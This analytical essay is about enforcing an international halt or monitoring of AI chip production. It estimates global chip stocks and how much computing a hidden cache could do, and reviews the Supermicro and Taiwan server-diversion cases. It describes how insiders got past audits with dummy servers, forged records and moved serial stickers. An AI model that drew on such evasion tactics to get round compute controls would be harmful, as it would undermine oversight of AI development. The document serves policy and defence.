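China is the main exception to the claim that a few companies in friendly countries control production. No one has a reliable count of the AI chips it makes, but earlier estimates give a rough ceiling. If the 660,000 smuggled H100e that Epoch AI estimates were a third of China's capacity at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million. Legal H20 imports made up another 220,000. That leaves about 1.1 million H100e for everything else, including Nvidia chips that China bought before the controls. Domestic chips then in use were therefore at most about 5 per cent of world capacity. This ceiling is uncertain because it depends on the smuggling estimate.

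Chinese production has become more important since then. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Eric Xu of Huawei as saying that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who predict a 90 per cent share for domestic chips. But Nvidia has largely lost this market for political reasons, so domestic chips can gain share without much growth in output. Prices suggest that chips are scarce. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reports that Chinese makers raised prices by up to 50 per cent within two months, and describes the rising cost of memory from foreign suppliers as an obstacle.

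Memory seems to limit Huawei more than logic does. Wccftech reports that the company has relied on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung that it stockpiled before export controls took effect. CXMT hoped to launch its own HBM3, a generation behind the HBM3E in Nvidia's B200, in the first half of 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT missed that date and had placed no orders for mass production. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described Chinese HBM in January as still in early verification. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume in late November.

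This dependence may not last. CXMT has no EUV machines and has to build fine patterns in several passes with older ones, which tends to produce more defects. But Notebookcheck reports that CXMT is on course to raise its total memory output from 200,000 wafers a month to 350,000 by the end of this year. Other Chinese companies are developing tools to stack the memory, and China could make HBM entirely by itself in several years, according to Tom's Hardware.

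If China stayed outside a ban, the countries in it could refuse to sell China machines, spare parts and memory. That would slow Chinese production, but factories with working equipment would carry on, and buyers who could no longer get new Nvidia chips would pay well for Huawei's Ascend chips. Smuggling could then reverse direction, with chips leaving China for countries that had banned them, just as CFCs were once smuggled out of countries where factories could still legally make them. A halt in Taiwan and the West would remove most of the world's new chips but leave one large lawful source, and a small part of its potential output would be enough to supply a black market.

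If China joined, inspectors would have to enter its logic and memory factories as well as TSMC's, and they would start out knowing less about the Chinese ones. Downing reports that Huawei already ships its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, so inspectors would need China to tell them who supplies this essential part. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest part of this case.

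China would also have a reason to refuse a halt. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China since 2022, and a halt would preserve that gap until the chips wore out. Monitored production could allow China a share of new chips in return for inspections, so it may be easier to agree on, even though more chips would leak. If China took part, smugglers would probably still end up with fewer chips than under a strict halt without China, as long as the leaks were modest.

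### Chips made just before a ban

Closing the factories wouldn't immediately end the supply of new chips, because many would already be partly finished. Chips take 16 weeks to go from logic fabrication to shipment, so nearly a third of a year's output is between those stages at any time. If output were 10 million H100e a year, as in the earlier illustration, that would be about 3 million H100e, half of them already packaged. Wafers still in the logic factories would add to this.

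Governments could let companies finish these chips, but then they would need a working tracking system for the first four months of a halt. Otherwise, they could have the parts destroyed under supervision. Storing the parts would be risky because dies and memory stacks keep for years, and anyone with a packaging line could join them later. Huawei's store of Samsung memory shows how long such a reserve can stay useful. Inspectors may also have trouble learning how many parts there are. Epoch AI can estimate Nvidia's and AMD's inventories from their financial accounts but leaves out those of Google and Amazon, which make chips mainly for their own use.

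Buyers who expected a ban would also rush to get chips before it took effect. The rush probably couldn't increase total production much at short notice, because logic wafers, packaging and HBM have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. A rush of a few months would mostly change who got the chips, with more going to people who planned to hide them. Years of negotiation would be worse, because CoWoS packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025, and at that pace each year adds almost as many chips as all the earlier years together.

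States might stock up on chipmaking machines too. Heise reports that ASML's sales to China rose sharply before export rules tightened. According to Parameter, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, rules out stockpiling because the machines are in working factories. That is still a problem for a chip ban, because a machine in a working factory can make chips for years after its maker stops selling to that country.

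One remedy is to start tracking chips before the ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide chip registry, records of each transfer and identity checks on buyers, as parts of a "pause button" that governments would prepare in advance. Without a system like this, inspectors would have to reconstruct the last months of sales from the manufacturers' invoices. Those invoices name the first buyer, which is little help if that buyer was a shell company that has since closed.

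## How many chips already exist, and what could they do?

Existing chips would remain after a production halt. Most of them belong to a few very large companies, whose data centres inspectors could find quickly. The black market would be limited to the rest, so its size would depend on how much computing power inspectors failed to account for and how many years those chips kept working.

### Counting the chips at the end of 2025

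Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to specific companies. Chinese companies held another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They give that number as an order of magnitude, without a calculation.

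These numbers are almost certainly in H100e, not chips. Epoch AI measures ownership in computing power, and the 71 per cent held by the five biggest owners is 14.3 million of 20.2 million H100e. Epoch AI also credits CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, with about 852,000 H100e, and xAI, which develops the Grok models, with about 550,000. The total is 15.7 million, the same figure that Koopmanschap and Barten report as traced chips.

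The number of physical chips is easy to confuse with the number of H100e because the two are about the same. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Slow chips in that total roughly balance fast ones. In Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table, an A100 counts as 0.32 H100e and Google's TPU v5e as 0.2, while Nvidia's B200 counts as 2.5.

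Inspectors would need both the number of chips and their total in H100 equivalents (H100e), because they would check chips one at a time while MIRI's draft sets its limit at 16 H100e. Seven B200s come to almost 18 H100e, so a single server with eight would be over the limit.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 9.3 million | 46% |
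| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

The Google figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in the table because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. That is the right way to count for a ban, since the owner would have to declare the chips.

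Epoch AI's January sales table lists about 700,000 H100e of Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 together, or 3.5 per cent of the world total. This is a better figure for Chinese-made chips than the ceiling of 1.1 million H100e calculated earlier. Most of the other chips that Chinese companies held were Nvidia chips bought legally, which Epoch AI estimates at 400,000 H100e. Western manufacturers' records would help inspectors find the Nvidia chips, but inspectors would depend on Huawei to find the Huawei chips.

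The world total is an estimate that Epoch AI derives mostly from company revenues and chip prices. Epoch AI's ranges for particular chips usually extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. The estimate leaves out smaller chip designers and unsold inventory, and Nvidia alone held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. A 5 per cent error in the total would be a million H100e, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten think would stay unaccounted for. Inspectors therefore couldn't measure a hidden stock by subtracting the known chips from an estimate like this, and would need the manufacturers' production and shipping records.

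### About 50 million H100e today

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace has held since the end of 2025, the stock has more than doubled, to about 48 million H100e in early December 2026.

Sales figures lead to a similar estimate. About 13 million of the 20.2 million H100e were sold during 2025. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 33 million H100e would be sold in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. Both calculations rely on Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement is weak evidence, but about 50 million seems reasonable.

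Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that as of July more than 60 very large data centres represented about 12 million H100e, roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed capacity. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100e in July, while the growth rate above gives about 35 million. But companies were still building some of those data centres, so the 12 million probably includes chips not yet installed.

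The number of physical chips has grown more slowly than their total computing power, because new chips are faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip. If all the chips sold this year were that fast, 30 million new H100e would be only 12 million chips, and inspectors would have to account for somewhat more than 30 million chips in total.

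The earlier black market example used a stock of 20 million H100e, with 0.2 per cent leaking each year. At the same rate, 100,000 H100e would leak from today's stock in the first year of a halt, instead of 40,000. Each further year of growth at this pace would more than double the stock that a ban has to control.

At any moment, a large part of the stock has also been sold but is not yet in use. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold, which implies that only 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. The other 4 million were with server makers, on lorries, or waiting for a data centre to get power. If that number has grown in line with sales, it is now about 10 million H100e. Most known smuggling cases involved chips at this stage, after a lawful sale but before installation.

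### Tracing chips to their owners

If ownership hasn't changed much since 2025, inspectors could account for nearly four fifths of the world's AI computing power by asking seven companies for their records. They would also need to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular buildings, using permits, company documents and satellite images, but a government could order the owners to provide the addresses.

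Appendix D of Scher and colleagues' agreement describes how to locate existing chips. Intelligence agencies and domestic police in the member states would work together. Owners would have to report their chips, and investigators would check the reports against supply-chain records, electricity use, public information and secret intelligence. Whistleblowers could report chips that owners had left out, and inspectors could demand access to suspicious sites at short notice.

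Investigators would probably rely mainly on sales records to trace existing chips. A chip designer knows which server maker received each batch, the server maker knows who bought the servers, and a reseller should have an invoice for the next sale. Investigators could follow a serial number along this chain until it reached a declared data centre or until somebody failed to produce the next invoice. MIRI also suggests interviewing technicians who build data centres, since they may remember where the racks went even if a company has destroyed its invoices.

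The drafters think finding the large data centres might take days or weeks. They considered staggered deadlines, under which owners would declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the 30 days after that. This would let inspectors start with the sites that have the most computing power. But owners of small clusters, which are the easiest to hide, would get more than a month's warning.

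The 3.36 million H100e that belonged to "everyone else" at the end of 2025 are harder to trace than the rest. Epoch AI thinks that neoclouds, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, may own most of them. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, and some overlap with what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments promote to build up national computing capacity. Sovereign AI projects brought in 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, whose governments presumably know where the projects are. Tesla had another 120,000 H100e for training its driving software. None of these chips seems especially hard to trace if the governments concerned cooperate.

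The same category probably contains most of the chips smuggled to China. Epoch AI assumes that none of them came from Nvidia's largest customers, since the known routes ran through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be a fifth of the category, and the top of its range, 1.6 million, would be nearly half. So Koopmanschap and Barten's guess of a million unaccounted for is plausible, and smuggled chips could make up most of it. If the same share of today's stock were missing, about 2.5 million H100e would be unaccounted for.

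Whether those chips stayed missing would depend largely on China. Vendors there have sold them openly, and some buyers must have installed them in ordinary commercial data centres. If China joined the ban, its police could find many of them by questioning the vendors. If it didn't, foreign investigators would be unable to trace the chips past the Chinese border.

### How much computing could a hidden stock do?

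MIRI's figure of two years, or 730 days, for 16 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP assumes that they run at half their peak speed, which its drafters call realistic but optimistic. If the work divides perfectly among any number of chips, N H100e would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in

16 × 730 / N = 11,680 / N days

and a run ten times as large would take ten times as long. This ignores networking limits. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections between them can leave them idle for much of the time. It also assumes that one person or organisation controls all N chips and uses them for nothing else.

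Proposals for international agreements set very different limits on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give a number. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit those above 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set the limit at 10²⁷ and would require licences or monitoring from 10²⁵. No proposal uses 10²⁶, but the table includes it to fill the gap.

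| Hidden computing power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e, MIRI's exempt maximum | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 50,000 H100e, 0.1% of today's stock | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days |
| 660,000 H100e, Epoch AI's smuggling median | 25 minutes | 4.2 hours | 42 hours | 18 days |
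| 1 million H100e, Koopmanschap and Barten's guess | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

For comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model from 2025 that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A thousand H100e could do that much in 58 days, and 50,000 in a little over a day.

The last two rows exaggerate what any actual smuggler could do. The 660,000 H100e that smugglers may have brought into China are slightly more than xAI owned at the end of 2025, but xAI had nearly all its chips in two large data centres. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, who would have to pool them or link their data centres to use them for one training run. A pool that large would also be hard to keep secret.

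The row for 1,000 H100e is more realistic. A Chinese vendor described an order of 2,000 chips to the *New York Times*. If those were H100s, the buyer could in principle reach MIRI's limit in six days, but would need 16 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. At the higher limit, the kind of black market journalists have found would threaten the agreement only if somebody gathered tens of thousands of chips.

A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but that helps only if models below it are safe. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit for these reasons, which means they have to worry about much smaller caches of chips.

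Their agreement also sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, meaning further training of an existing model. Sixteen H100s would do that much in 73 days, so an owner who had downloaded a capable model could break this rule without having enough chips to have to declare them. Inspectors wouldn't be watching those chips, though the rule might still deter people who fear an informer or a police search.

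Two of the proposals also limit speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 5,000 H100s running 8-bit operations. Aguirre would set the limit at 10²⁰, or about 50,000 H100s. Licensing would start at about 50 H100s under Miotti and colleagues' proposal and 500 under Aguirre's, while monitoring would start at 16 under MIRI's draft. Inspectors could therefore ignore a server room with 400 H100s under Aguirre's rules, but MIRI's draft would require those chips to be in a declared site.

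### Why the number matters more than the share

The table supports Scher and colleagues' point that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, whatever their share of the total. A million H100e made up 5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and make up about 2 per cent today, but they would take 17 minutes to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in either case.

Even a very high success rate may therefore not be enough. If inspectors accounted for 99.9 per cent of the present stock, they would miss 50,000 H100e. To miss no more than 1,000, they would have to account for 99.998 per cent. Few companies could track their computer equipment that accurately, though a bank might manage it with its cash.

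The danger from missing chips also depends on how many owners hold them. If 5,000 owners had ten H100e each, none would have enough to worry MIRI. The danger would come from a buyer who collected all 50,000, and that buyer would have to approach many strangers, some of whom might be police. A company that had hidden all 50,000 before the ban wouldn't have to take that risk. Inspectors should therefore care more about one missing shipment of 2,000 chips than about 2,000 missing chips that went to different universities.

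A black market's share of the world's computing power does matter for some purposes. A black-market cloud company with 0.1 per cent of it couldn't take much business from the lawful ones. A government that wanted hidden chips for a military advantage would also care how much computing power its rivals had. And if lawful companies could train models with 10²⁷ FLOP, someone who secretly trained one with 10²⁵ might only get a worse version of what was already on sale. The argument for counting chips in absolute terms is strongest under an agreement like MIRI's, which holds everyone else's training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, so that a single forbidden run could put a cheat well ahead.

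### How long would the chips last?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia AI chips typically last three to six years before they break or their owners retire them. At that rate, most of the hidden stock would be gone within a decade of a halt, but it could last longer because owners would have much less reason to retire chips that still work.

Companies currently replace chips because newer ones do more for the same money and electricity. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5) between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. For all notable models, not only the largest, the median was closer to two years. Over the same period, chips became about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. A company with a limited power supply can therefore do more computing by replacing old chips that still work.

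If no factory made newer chips, this reason for scrapping old ones would largely disappear. The cost of electricity alone would rarely justify it. An A100 uses 400 watts, or about 800 including cooling and the rest of the data centre. Running it all year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $700. Before any worldwide ban, one broker's customers in China were paying about $50,000 for a banned chip. Even though an A100 has only a third of an H100's speed, an owner facing prices like that for a replacement would have little reason to scrap it to save $700 a year.

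Owners already keep old chips longer when new ones are scarce. In estimating CoreWeave's holdings, Epoch AI assumes that the company retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023, when it was adding many H100s. For 2026, Epoch assumes no retirements because demand for older chips is still strong. These are modeling assumptions, not observations, but they make economic sense.

Obsolescence matters even less to someone attempting a forbidden training run. An H100 will do as many operations per second in 2035 as it does today, if it still works. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's argument that a state outside the agreement would have fewer useful chips over time therefore depends mostly on chips breaking. If monitored production continued, old chips would fall behind newer ones commercially, but a training run could still use the old chips to reach a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

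Evidence on physical failure is scarcer. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days it recorded 148 interruptions that it blamed on faulty GPUs and 72 on their high-bandwidth memory. If each interruption involved a different chip, 1.3 per cent of the chips had a fault in that time, equivalent to about 9 per cent a year.

That rate could be too high or too low for a hidden stock. Some of the faulty chips presumably worked again after a restart or repair, so fewer than 9 per cent a year would have been lost for good. But these were fairly new chips in a professionally run data centre, and older chips might fail more often, especially in a badly cooled warehouse. If the lifespan of three to six years did reflect physical failure, between 17 and 33 per cent of chips would be lost each year. I would guess about 10 per cent for a competent operator, but there is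 little evidence for this.

If a stock of 50 million H100e shrank by 10 per cent a year, it would take almost nine years to fall to 20 million, roughly what the world had at the end of 2025. At 20 per cent a year, it would take about four. Age would make little difference at first, because companies bought around three fifths of today's computing power within the past year. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, but even if owners had scrapped every chip sold in 2022 and 2023, the total would be only about 1.6 million H100e lower.

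### Repair and spare parts

Many failures in an AI server occur in fans, power supplies, cables and ordinary processors, all of which would stay on sale under a ban on AI chips. When an H100 itself fails, a technician can usually swap the module that carries it. The packaging plant bonds the chip's logic die and memory stacks together, so replacing a bad stack takes specialised equipment, and under a ban the only replacements would come from old stock.

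Dead servers would therefore be valuable for parts. If two servers with eight chips each had four failures between them, their owner could use the 12 working chips to fill one server and half of the other, and keep the leftover parts as spares. This is another reason for MIRI's rule that the destruction of broken chips be certified. Without it, a declared data centre could sell its "broken" servers to someone who needed only one part from each.

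A hidden operator would find it harder to keep its chips running. It couldn't return a faulty chip to Nvidia or call the server maker for help, and buying many unusual parts might attract attention. Newer systems may also be harder to maintain. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 liquid-cooled chips and their special network switches in one rack, so a small repair shop would have more trouble with it than with an air-cooled server.

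Governments would have to decide whether factories could keep making replacement boards and memory for lawful repairs at the declared data centres. If production continued, some of these parts could reach the black market as well, but if it stopped, the lawful chips would wear out as quickly as the hidden ones. A sensible compromise would be to exchange each new part for the broken one, so that a data centre couldn't order more parts than it needed.

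### The most that a hidden stock could ever do

Failures put an upper limit on the total computing that a hidden stock can deliver. Let Q be the amount it could do in its first year if every chip kept working, and let r be the share of chips lost each year. Even with no losses until the end of the first year, the total over all future years is

Q + Q(1 − r) + Q(1 − r)² + … = Q / r

A stock of chips that loses 10 per cent a year can deliver at most ten times its first-year output over its lifetime, and one that loses a third a year can deliver at most three times. If chips fail more often as they age, the total is smaller. Keeping half the chips switched off as spares would spread the work over more years but wouldn't add much to the total, assuming that chips wear out mainly through use.

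On MIRI's assumptions, one H100e does about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The results for a yearly loss of 10 per cent are:

| Hidden stock | First year | All future years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000 H100e | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 50,000 H100e | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 660,000 H100e | 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

A cache of 1,000 H100e could never complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, because the chips would fail before doing a third of it. Completing the run would take at least 3,200 H100e at this loss rate, or about 10,700 if a third of the chips failed each year. Wear would give real protection against small caches being used to exceed the limits in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

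Chip failure would give almost no protection at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Hidden chips equivalent to 1,000 H100s would finish a run of that size in 12 days, when hardly any had failed, and could do about 310 such runs before the last chip failed. They could do half of those runs within the first seven years. A ban that has to last for decades would therefore face most of the danger from hidden chips near the beginning, when its inspectors would have the least experience.

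These totals apply only if the hidden stock receives no new chips. An operator that has 1,000 H100e and loses 10 per cent a year has to replace 100 H100e annually to stay at full strength. That takes 40 B200s, or five servers, out of a declared stock of tens of millions of chips.

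## Could insiders keep diverting chips?

A hidden operator with 1,000 H100e could replace the chips that fail in a year with five stolen servers. The easiest way to get them would be through someone who already works with chips, such as a sales manager or a data-centre technician. In 2026 prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan charged insiders in two large cases, and the prosecutors' accounts describe the checks that the accused had to get past.

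### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to illegally divert US AI technology: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The indictment doesn't name the company, which is widely believed to be Supermicro.

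According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company. It had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly forged records so that the manufacturer would approve the orders.

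The $2.5 billion is the value of what the pass-through company bought. Prosecutors put a value on the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. If the price per unit of computing power was the same as in Epoch AI's estimate for the whole case, that would be about 29,000 H100e.

The buyer was supposed to be keeping the servers in a warehouse. The defendants allegedly filled it with thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and later reused some of them for a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Fortune (2026) quoted a comment that Supermicro's compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme.

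Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He admitted the three conspiracy charges in the original indictment and a fourth count of conspiring to obstruct justice. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it has cut ties with all three.

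### The Taiwan case

The rules for buying servers with Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, looked strict. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, had to document who would use the servers and for what, and could not resell them, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). For an order of more than eight servers, Nvidia and Supermicro staff also had to inspect the site.

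Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung allege that a dealer, Flying Tiger Technology, got onto the whitelist by undisclosed means and planned to resell 130 servers. The servers were supposedly going to a Chief Telecom data centre that didn't have enough electricity or bandwidth for them. An Nvidia distribution manager, also surnamed Chang but not the Supermicro defendant, allegedly told Nvidia that the checks were complete and asked it to approve the order. Supermicro then agreed to the sale.

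PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 servers went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities stopped the other 56 before they left Taiwan. If each server held eight chips and a B300 counts for as much as a B200, the 74 that got through had about 1,500 H100e, enough to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in eight days. Prosecutors say the head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, received more than $21.2 million from the resales, or about $286,000 a server.

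In August 2026 prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery over the exports. They charged a ninth in a related case about money siphoned from a distributor (Taipei Times, 2026). Nobody is charged with the export itself, because sending the chips to China isn't a crime in Taiwan (The Korea Times, 2026). So the case is largely about employees deceiving their own companies. Prosecutors want prison terms of up to five years for seven of the defendants.

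These remain allegations. Nvidia says it investigated thoroughly and found no sign that its employee knew of the diversion (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager*). Its representatives also told Taiwanese political officials that Chang shouldn't be under investigation, and the officials replied that they had no role in the case. On 4 December, Nvidia said it was reviewing whether shipments from Taiwan had broken US export rules (정, 2026, *엔비디아 대만 법인 직원 등 AI칩 中 밀수출로 기소돼*). Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of two former employees.

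### What the schemes needed

According to prosecutors, both schemes needed staff who could push a sale through, a customer who looked real, checks that someone could fool, and buyers in China. A ban would remove some of these.

| Requirement | Supermicro case | Taiwan case | Under monitored production | Under a production halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over sales | A co-founder and a manager in the Taiwan office | An Nvidia manager and two Supermicro sales managers | Remains, but inspectors also check the sale | Gone for new chips |
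| A plausible customer | A company in Southeast Asia | A whitelisted dealer and a real data centre | Must be a declared data centre | Gone for new chips |
| Weak checks | Dummy servers and forged records | A site check that an insider allegedly vouched for | Could remain | Could remain for existing chips |
| A ready market | Brokers with customers in China | Several Chinese buyers | Open dealing ends if China joins; secret buyers stay | The same |

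A production halt would have stopped both schemes at the purchase order. Monitored production should also have stopped them, if the inspectors did their work, because neither set of servers ended up in the data centre or warehouse where it was supposed to be. Under MIRI's draft, new chips must go to a declared cluster, so thousands of servers sitting in a rented warehouse for months would be suspicious even if all were genuine.

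Simple checks could have exposed both deceptions. A server with eight B300s draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 such servers need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. An inspector could have asked the electricity company whether Chief Telecom had that much power to spare. In the warehouse, trying to switch on one randomly chosen dummy would have revealed the deception. Random checks are poor at finding a few missing chips among millions, but here the auditors needed a better test rather than a bigger sample, because nearly everything on the shelves may have been fake.

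The people who vouched for these customers worked for companies that wanted the sale. Nvidia may have approached Taiwanese officials only to support an employee it believed innocent, but a manufacturer in that position is a poor sole judge of whether its own sales were legitimate. MIRI's draft gives the final say to outside inspectors, who earn no commission but could still be bribed.

After a halt, the sales managers would have no new chips to sell. The main risk would come from insiders who move, repair and dispose of old ones.

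### Counting chips and counting plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. In nuclear material accounting, each site keeps a running balance of its uranium and plutonium and regularly checks it against what is physically there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as about enough for a bomb, so its inspectors try to detect a loss of that size.

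At most power reactors this is fairly easy, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers that inspectors can count. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, holds its material as liquids and powders in tanks and pipes. Staff have to measure it, and every measurement has some error. A large plant can handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. A patient thief could take a good deal without anyone being able to tell the loss from measurement error.

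Leonid Smirnov did much the same on a small scale in 1992. Over several months, he took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, where he worked. He took it in more than 20 small portions and stayed within the losses that the institute's rules allowed for, and the theft never showed up in the accounts. Police caught him by chance when they arrested some of his neighbours for another theft.

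Countable items have gone missing too. In November 1993 a Russian naval officer, Alexei Tikhomirov, broke into a store near Murmansk and took pieces of submarine fuel containing about 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium. The navy knew of the theft within a day but needed more than six months to recover the fuel. In Connecticut, the Millstone nuclear plant reported in 2000 that two used fuel rods were missing, about twenty years after its records had last shown them. Nobody found them, and the owner concluded that they had most likely gone to a low-level waste site by mistake.

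Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted individually. If a chip goes missing, inspectors can find out its serial number, when it was last seen, and who was responsible for it then. They would have no such details for 5 kilograms missing from a plutonium balance. They can also tell a working chip from a replica by running a calculation on it.

The advantage shrinks as the number of items grows. The world now has somewhat more than 30 million AI chips. If clerks made an honest mistake in one entry out of 10,000, about 3,000 chips would seem to be missing in a worldwide stocktaking. A theft of 100 chips would look like more of these errors until someone had checked every case. A register that large starts to resemble a plutonium balance, where a thief can hide within the normal level of error. Unlike with plutonium, inspectors can resolve chip discrepancies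 one by one, if they have enough people and don't get used to ignoring them. Millstone's missing rods are a warning, since the plant had far fewer items to track.

Inspectors would have to detect missing chips quickly as well as accurately. The IAEA tries to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because turning it into a weapon might take no longer. For chips, the equivalent period is the length of a forbidden training run, and 1,000 H100e would take 12 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. To have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the loss of 1,000 chips from 30 million, inspectors would have to check about 69,000 at random. Repeating this every 12 days would take around 2.1 million checks a year, about fifteen times as many items as the IAEA examines. In the Supermicro case, nearly three months passed between the diversions of spring 2025 and the August audit. A single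 group with 29,000 H100e could have reached MIRI's limit in about ten hours.

Inspectors on foot can't work at that pace, so a ban with a limit as low as MIRI's would need the electronic roll call mentioned earlier. Each chip would prove its identity several times a day with a secret key stored inside it. Large data centres already monitor their chips continuously for faults, so an employee who removed a working chip would normally trigger an alert. To hide the theft, they would also have to feed the monitoring system false data or find a colleague who could. Someone who extracted a chip's key could use it to make another device answer in the chip's place, but if every chip had its own key, they would have to extract the key from each chip they took.

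### Chips in transit

A roll call works only for chips that are switched on and connected. Chips on a lorry can't answer.

Under MIRI's draft, owners of small clusters may have to move them to declared sites within the first 120 days. If 2 per cent of today's roughly 50 million H100e had to move, a million H100e would be moved during those four months, when inspectors would have the least experience. Leaving more clusters where they are would reduce the risk of diversion in transit but give inspectors more sites to visit.

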